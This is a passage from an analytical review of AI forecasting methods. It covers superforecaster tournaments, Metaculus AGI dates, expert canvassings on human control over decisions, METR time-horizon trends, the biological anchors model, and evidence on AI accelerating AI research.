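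### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute tested whether debate could bring opposing forecasters closer together. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers scored long-range answers partly by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

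The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with 2.1% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. LEAP's experts later put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow, which is about the same range as between the two groups in 2022.

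After four months, neither side had persuaded the other much. The organisers found this puzzling, because people who were only weighing evidence should have learned something from one another. They suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not be tested for a long time. Participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. The disagreement may also have persisted simply because nothing that happened during those four months could have shown who was right about 2100.

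Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how people express them. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction in odds, such as one in a million, the estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for percentages. Nobody knows whether specialists and superforecasters would show the same effect. If they do, the gap between their estimates of 3% and 0.38% would mean little.

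### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that domain experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. These four surprises are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear, because all of them followed from faster progress in the same kind of system.

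The same forecasters had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters could not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

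Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to 2100, so a government can't find the best guide to the end of the century just by picking the forecasters who did best on questions about 2025. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

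LEAP's shorter record also suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares panel forecasts, including his own, with later results. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

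The panel also expected AI to manage tasks of only a little over three hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. This measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks of different lengths. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

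Another of Todd's comparisons is less convincing. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues cite estimates for late 2024 that already range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the difference may be measurement error. Todd, who has argued since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, also chose which forecasts to discuss. He acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. So far, the panel has underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would advance, but not how much AI would change the wider economy.

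### Metaculus and AI forecasters

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can submit probabilities for outcomes defined in advance. Two of its best-known questions set different thresholds for AGI. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass for human in a written conversation, do well on a university-entrance mathematics exam and master an old video game, among other tests. To meet the stricter threshold, a system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecast dates of August 2028 for the easier threshold and October 2032 for the stricter one.

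The stricter date is still 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the Metaculus tests are easier to pass than the institute's. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users sign up on their own, while LEAP invites its experts.

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for AGI, including those that require robotics, fell from 50 years away to five as of 2025, which implies arrival around 2030. The estimate that requires robotics has since moved about two years later, although rounding may exaggerate the change. It moved later while AI was beating most short-range forecasts. Users may have grown more doubtful about robots, or about whether anyone will bother to run the exact tests the question requires.

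AI systems now forecast almost as well as the platform's best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points. Astral Codex Ten claims that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, at a fraction of the cost. However, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

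There is disagreement about how soon superforecasters expect AI to overtake them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary of its fifth wave made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's chances of beating them, while the full report was more guarded. Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters and has an interest in the answer.

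### Why markets price distant events badly

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The estimate is reliable only if traders who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2075 if AI assistants make most household decisions, and it trades at 40 cents. A trader who is certain this won't happen can buy the opposite contract for 60 cents and collect $1 in 2075. But the same 60 cents saved at 4% a year would grow to about $4.10 by then, so she has no financial reason to make the trade that would help correct the price.

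Over five years, the same savings would grow to only 73 cents, so buying the contract would be better. A market could reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders commit. Traders would still have to trust the company to exist in 2075 and to interpret the contract fairly. According to Astral Codex Ten, disputes over contract wording already spoil questions about the near future.

The prize for a correct forecast about AI may also lose its value. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich by 2075 has little use for an extra dollar then, and nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone.

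## Canvassings and polls about human control over decisions

Most forecasts from surveys and panels are about what AI will be able to do. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina have asked more directly whether people will keep control of their own decisions. They do this mainly through canvassings, in which they write to a long list of people they consider experts and publish the answers of whoever replies. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center has also commissioned polls of random samples of American adults.

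### Control over decisions in 2035

In the summer of 2022, 540 people answered a question from Pew Research Center and Elon University about whether designers would build the AI systems of 2035 to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" that affects them. Fifty-six percent said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie, *The Future of Human Agency*, 2023).

The question's wording sets several conditions. Someone who expects every AI assistant to have an override hidden deep in a settings menu could answer no because of the word "easily". The question is only about design, so someone who expects an easy override that hardly anybody uses should answer yes.

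Stephen Downes, a Canadian digital technology researcher who took part, published his full answer on his blog. He pointed out that the question could be about whether such technology is possible, whether some of it will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. He was sure it would exist but doubted that companies would offer it to people.

Downes gave the example of a thermostat that sets the temperature according to the owner's health and finances and the price of energy. A homeowner could presumably override it, but a tenant might not be allowed to. Someone whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan cannot override the decision, and Downes saw no reason why an applicant should be able to. A shopper in 2035 could reject every recommendation and still have little control over the options, because the seller's AI may decide which products and prices shoppers see.

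### Reasons for answering yes or no

Many of those who answered "no" thought that the companies and governments running AI systems have little to gain from giving users more control. Christopher Savage, a lawyer in Washington, expected most systems to come from organisations that want to steer people's decisions. Others thought the systems would be too complicated for ordinary users to direct.

Paul Jones, an information scientist, put more of the responsibility on users, who can change the default settings of a search engine but rarely do. This was a common reason for answering no, but it supports a different prediction, that people won't use the controls they have. If many respondents reasoned this way, fewer than 56% may have expected designers to leave the controls out.

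Those who answered yes often argued that companies must protect users' control to keep users' trust and stay ahead of competitors. Others expected laws, design standards and public understanding to catch up with AI. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted laws under which regulators would shut down systems that lack adequate human oversight. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought AI would advise on the most serious decisions without making them, because its developers know how hard human judgement is to replace.

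Competition can protect people's control only if they can compare products and switch. A thermostat buyer can do both, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's scoring software and may not know it exists. The market argument is therefore much stronger for household devices than for institutions' decisions about people, where control depends more on laws of the kind Rotenberg expects. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought that people in 2035 would be asking which humans are in control, a question about collective control as much as individual autonomy.

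### What a nonrandom canvassing can show

Pew Research Center emailed its invitation to more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and encouraged them to share the link. It received about one reply for every twenty invitations. Of the 342 respondents who gave their main field, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% were futurists or consultants, and 7% were technology developers or administrators. Pew warns that the results apply only to the people who answered.

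Suppose Pew invited 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 would answer no and 6,000 would answer yes. If 8% of the first group replied, but only 4% of the second because they were less worried, Pew would receive 320 noes and 240 yeses. It would publish a result of 57% no, almost the same as its actual result, even though most of the people it invited would have said yes. Inviting ten times as many people would not correct the error if the same imbalance persisted. AI Impacts could at least look for such an imbalance in its surveys by comparing the researchers who replied with those who didn't.

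The introduction to Pew's question may also have influenced the answers, since it told respondents that people were already "outsourcing some decision-making and autonomy to digital tools". Pew describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will have easy control, so some of the yes answers may express hope rather than expectation.

A canvassing is much better for collecting reasons than for counting opinions. Downes's point about tenants and their thermostats is useful whether or not anyone else thought of it. Readers can check whether a reason is sound and which kinds of decision it applies to, even though the replies don't show how many experts agree with it.

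### Agency, deep thinking and decision-making

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University invited more than 2,000 experts to predict how life with AI would change twelve human traits by 2035, and 301 replied. For nine of the traits, including agency, empathy and mental well-being, between 36% and 50% of respondents expected more harm than good. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) describes the expected change in these nine traits as mostly negative, which overstates the agreement because none of them had a negative majority. Respondents were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

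In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a random sample of 1,005 American adults the same questions. The figures below for the public come from the center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), and those for experts come from Anderson and Rainie.

| Trait | Experts who replied: more negative change | Experts who replied: more positive change | US adults: more negative change | US adults: more positive change |
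|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 53% | 14% |
| Thinking analytically about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% | 53% | 10% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 38% | 24% |

The public figures represent American adults as a whole, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, while the expert figures describe only the 301 people who replied. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) lists agency among the traits that concerned the two groups similarly. About the same share of each group expected negative change, but the experts who replied were almost three times as likely as the public to expect mostly positive change. The center also notes that AI developed quickly in the six months between the two studies and that a larger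 share of the public than of the experts answered "I don't know".

The experts who replied were pessimistic about agency but optimistic about decision-making. These views are compatible if people make better decisions with an AI assistant while becoming less able to decide without one. Lior Zalmanson of Tel Aviv University thought people would feel they were commanding a perfect servant while the company behind the AI gained influence over their choices. Anderson and Rainie call this a "paradox of control".

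Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, noted that most people find mental effort unpleasant and feared that they would leave difficult thinking to AI and get out of practice. Pamela Wisniewski of Vanderbilt University thought the effect depends on when people start using AI for a task, since it saves time for someone who can already summarise a text but means a child who has never learned misses the practice. Experiments on reliance can test such claims far better than counting opinions can.

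More of the public expected harm than benefit for all twelve traits. Yet only 25% thought AI would change what it means to be human mostly for the worse, and 41% expected good and bad changes in equal measure. People with more education were more negative about the traits, although they are usually more positive about new technology. *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (Project Liberty Institute, 2025) describes a later American survey in which majorities were negative about AI's effect on creative thinking and relationships. Opinions about its effect on solving problems and making difficult decisions were more balanced, but still slightly negative.

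### AI specialists and the public

AI specialists seem much more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effects. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a nationally representative sample of 5,410 American adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally, by 76% to 24%. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a beneficial effect on jobs.

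These results are consistent with the gloomier answers that Elon received about agency. Pew's experts work in AI, while Elon canvasses a much broader group. The questions also differ, since a person can expect AI to improve medicine and raise incomes and still think that people will decide less for themselves. AI specialists also earn their living from the technology. A programmer whose salary rises because of AI has good reason to expect to benefit personally, but that is little evidence about a call-centre worker's prospects.

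### Daily life in 2040

*Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes Elon University's canvassing of 328 experts in the autumn of 2023. About 250 of them rated AI's effects on different parts of everyday life, and the full figures are on a companion page, *research methodologies* (2024). Seventy-two percent expected AI's impact on day-to-day work tasks to be more positive than negative, and the same share expected this for shopping. Only 15% expected a mainly positive effect on personal relationships, while 47% expected a negative one, and 79% expected a negative effect on privacy. In a separate poll of 1,021 American adults that autumn, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that two-thirds also expected AI to harm privacy.

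Respondents could expect large changes without believing in AGI. Forty-five percent thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI exists, and 49% thought it unlikely. Some predicted that people would have lifelike avatars that carry out tasks for them using data collected since birth, or that many people would form close relationships with bots.

Respondents could have rated shopping highly without expecting shoppers to have more control. In an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Stephan Adelson, a digital-health consultant, predicted that companies would program personal AI advisers to present profitable products as helpful advice. Shopping would then become easier, but companies would gain more influence over what customers bought.

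Evelyne Tauchnitz, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, described how people could lose freedom without choosing to. Each new use of AI surveillance might make streets a little safer or life a little more convenient, so few would object. Removing it later would be much harder, because no official would want the blame for an attack that the cameras might have prevented. Her argument assumes that people notice the benefits of each step more readily than the loss of freedom, and a rating of AI's overall impact doesn't measure whether they do.

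### Proposals for keeping control

For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), Elon University invited more than 4,000 experts to say how people could cope with a larger role for AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 386 replied, and 251 of them wrote at least a sentence or two. Eighty-two percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in ten to twenty years.

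Fifty-six percent of respondents expected AI, once it has that larger role, to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. A film recommendation and an automated refusal of welfare benefits would both count, so the figure doesn't measure how many respondents expected people to lose control. Respondents were divided over how most people would feel about AI's influence over their lives, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the opposite and 33% equal amounts. These figures come from the full table of results, which differs slightly from the executive summary.

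Among respondents, 53% thought most people would be at least somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI, while 45% expected little or no resilience. Many essay writers thought people would accept AI's influence passively and feel no need for resilience. A person who happily let an assistant make every decision might therefore seem well adjusted while losing much of her autonomy.

Respondents put institutions first because they thought individual determination was not enough when AI is part of hiring, lending and health care. They wanted governments to require independent safety audits before companies release AI systems and to give people a way to contest automated decisions. They suggested that developers build in pauses to give human overseers time to think, and that businesses keep some kinds of work free of AI. Schools would teach people how technology shapes their goals and values, and communities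 would set up citizens' assemblies and places to live without constant AI monitoring.

A right to contest decisions would help Downes's loan applicant, who cannot override the bank. Built-in pauses are harder to sustain because many users prefer convenience, so a developer that adds them could lose customers to one that doesn't. Rules that bind all developers would remove that disadvantage, which supports the case for starting with institutions.

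Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected to the idea that people must adapt at all. She argued that it treats AI as inevitable, when societies can decide politically whether its benefits justify its drawbacks. In the published closed questions, respondents could predict a small role for AI, but not whether people would choose to limit it.

Similar essays may also be less independent than they look, because some writers used a language model. Of those who answered a question about this, 26% reported using one at least somewhat, compared with 18% in the 2025 study.

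### Why answers from different years do not form a trend

Pew and Elon also asked in 2018 about the effects of AI by 2030. South China Morning Post's *AI in 2030* reports that about two-thirds of nearly 1,000 experts thought AI would leave humanity better off. Optimism seems to have fallen steeply since then. In 2022, 44% expected easy control, and in early 2025, 29% expected mostly positive change in agency.

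But the questions were different. In 2018, according to Saylor Academy, respondents said whether AI would help most people be better off, which they could answer without thinking about control. In 2022, respondents had to choose yes or no, while in 2025 they could also answer that they expected equal amounts of good and bad change, as 16% did for agency. The group of people surveyed also changed. Elon invited 4,000 experts for the 2026 study, 2,000 of whom it had added to its list only in the second half of 2025.

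Someone who has always expected AI to make people healthier, but also to leave more of their decisions to companies, could have given a positive answer in 2018 and negative ones in 2022 and 2025 without changing her mind. To find out whether opinions have shifted, Pew and Elon would have to ask the same question in the same words each time, either to the same people or to new random samples of a clearly defined group.

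## Trend extrapolation and models of economic growth

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend, or model how computing power, research and economic output affect one another, instead of polling people. Both methods make the assumptions explicit, so a reader can change one and see how far the forecast date moves. But to forecast as far as 2060 or 2100, a forecaster has to assume that today's trends, or the relationships in the model, will hold for decades.

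### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

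An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizon using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 was still close to seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

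| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January table, which came out before METR corrected a calculation mistake in March. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

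METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

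### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so growing from a 16-hour horizon to a one-year horizon takes about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, a system would reach a one-year horizon in September 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in June 2030 if it doubles every seven.

Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026 leaves fewer than six doublings, which would end in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months each, or in early 2030 at seven months each. The newer measurement makes little difference to the result.

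People who extrapolated the trend over short periods have tended to be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". If Faisal's figure is right, the horizon had reached the top of her range by November.

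### Why the line says little about 2060

If the same trend continued to 2060, even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would pass a quadrillion working years, hundreds of times all the work that everyone who ever lived could have done. No task is that long, so the trend must slow or the measure must stop being meaningful well before then.

The current data are not enough to predict where growth in METR's time horizon will level off. Growth that eventually levels off follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If the horizon had a ceiling of 200 hours, the S-curve would be at 14.8 hours when the exponential reached 16, only 7% lower. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to detect that difference. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and it warns that tiny changes in early data would give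 very different ceilings for an S-curve.

The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks, where the forecasts start. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Switching from the old suite to the new one also shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing the best systems within two years of release, so extending a trend to 2060 would need many successive suites that all measure the same thing.

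A 50% success rate is far too low for most delegated decisions. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, somewhat longer than the figure Todd cites. If the model's 50% horizon was 16 hours, the same type of curve implies a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Nobody therefore knows how quickly AI is approaching the reliability people would want before letting it pay their mortgage.

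METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. Each has clear instructions and a result that software can check, and the people METR times have no more background knowledge than a new employee. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. The comparison included self-driving and operating a computer, though with weaker data. For the November update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

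AI may perform far worse on real work than on clean tasks. Using company data, Naam estimates that AI has an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends would predict horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay the forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would undermine the extrapolation much more.

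But OpenAI warns that its staff may give AI different tasks as models improve, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report. If the tasks get harder, success rates will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger on how reliable AI is at work now than on how fast it is improving.

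### The biological anchors model

Time horizons describe what AI systems can do, but not what it costs to improve them. In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, Cotra addressed that cost in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. She then used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 calculations. The highest was all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. Another used the size of the human genome. The remaining three, which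 together got 65% of the weight, assumed an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain and differed in how long each piece of training experience had to be.

Cotra then projected that better algorithms would halve the calculations needed every two to three years, and that the price of a calculation would halve every two and a half years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. For each anchor, transformative AI becomes affordable when that budget can buy the calculations needed. Cotra weighted all the anchors and got a median date of about 2050.

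A simplified version uses a single training requirement, 10^33 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and assumes that a dollar bought 10^17 calculations in 2020. By 2040, a dollar buys 256 times as many, and the largest budget is about $180 billion, enough for 4.6 × 10^30 calculations. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, it falls to 3.9 × 10^30 by 2040, and training becomes affordable that year. If they instead cut the requirement to a third every year, training becomes affordable by 2031.

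The faster rate is closer to what happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, compared with about sevenfold under Cotra's assumption. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but even at the slowest rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, 1.5 times a year, the requirement halves in about 20 months.

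Cotra also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that AI would have to learn long tasks from equally long experiences, which would make training far more expensive. Systems have since learned to do hours of programming with far less training than that would have required. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world.

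The biological anchors did little to narrow the forecast, because the largest is 10^17 times the smallest. The median therefore depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives to each. The model remains valuable because it separated the forecast into parts that others could check and replace.

### Davidson's feedback model

In Cotra's model, the pace of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this dependence in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, as AI improves, it takes over more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, which speeds up research and improves AI further. Investors who see the profits also pay for more computing power. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, measured by economic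 value, to being able to do all of it.

A loop like this doesn't have to cause runaway growth, because research problems also get harder. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

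Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

The estimated return to research is one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Effort therefore has to grow as fast as algorithms improve to maintain the pace. Raising the ECI by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If companies don't add researchers or chips, progress will slow unless the better AI increases research effort by at least 15% for each point gained.

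The productivity increase per ECI point was probably smaller over the period Cunningham and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a comparable later system made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to have a larger effect as AI improves.

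The loop can also stop after it starts. If software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. Companies that share improvements may create a loop across the industry even if none has one internally, so studying a single company could miss it.

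### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and its overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times on easily measured tasks.

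Many close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster progress. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

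OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. By its own measurements, its models have gained 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025, which is faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024, but far from double. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Staff told the company that people had supplied most of the central ideas behind its latest models.

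Anthropic's employees said in informal polls and interviews that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. Taken literally, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least four and a half points higher. But METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

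People can also be many times faster at one part of their job without getting much more done. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a programmer who spends half her time writing code and the other half deciding what to write and checking whether it was useful. If AI makes the coding instant, she can at most double her output. Research at Anthropic is probably faster because of AI, but the evidence does not yet show that the speed-up would continue if the company stopped adding chips and people.

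### Spending, power, chips and data

Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Under Cotra's assumption about prices, a dollar buys about a third more computation each year, so the cost of the largest run must more than triple annually to sustain that growth. Starting from $1 billion, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, in less than ten years. The trend therefore cannot last until 2060 unless chips become cheaper much faster or AI makes the world economy vastly larger.

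Electricity could run out sooner. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI used 1% of a country's electricity, and the country's AI computing power grew at that rate while chips became 40% more efficient each year, AI would need the country's entire present supply in five and a half years. Data-centre builders also face local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues say caused at least 20 American projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

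Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. The tightest limits were power and chips, whose supply depended on scarce capacity for advanced packaging and fast memory. Data may run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can create new training problems, perhaps with AI's help, but this works best where software can check the answers.

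Cunningham and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute adds about ten ECI points a year and better algorithms add about seven. By these estimates, if compute stopped growing, AI progress would slow by more than half even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for experiments and many recent improvements have mainly helped the largest models.

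Research also tends to get harder. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density at the historical rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI could do the work of the extra researchers, which is why Davidson's loop matters so much to forecasts beyond 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

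### Growth models that reach 2100

Economists can model 2100 without predicting any particular AI system, because their models need only assumptions about how much work machines can do and how output feeds back into investment and research. Their projections differ enormously. After 74 years, an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 4.3 times as large, while one growing by 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, would be about 270 million times as large. Physical limits make 74 years of 30% growth hard to believe, but even a decade of it would multiply output nearly 14 times.

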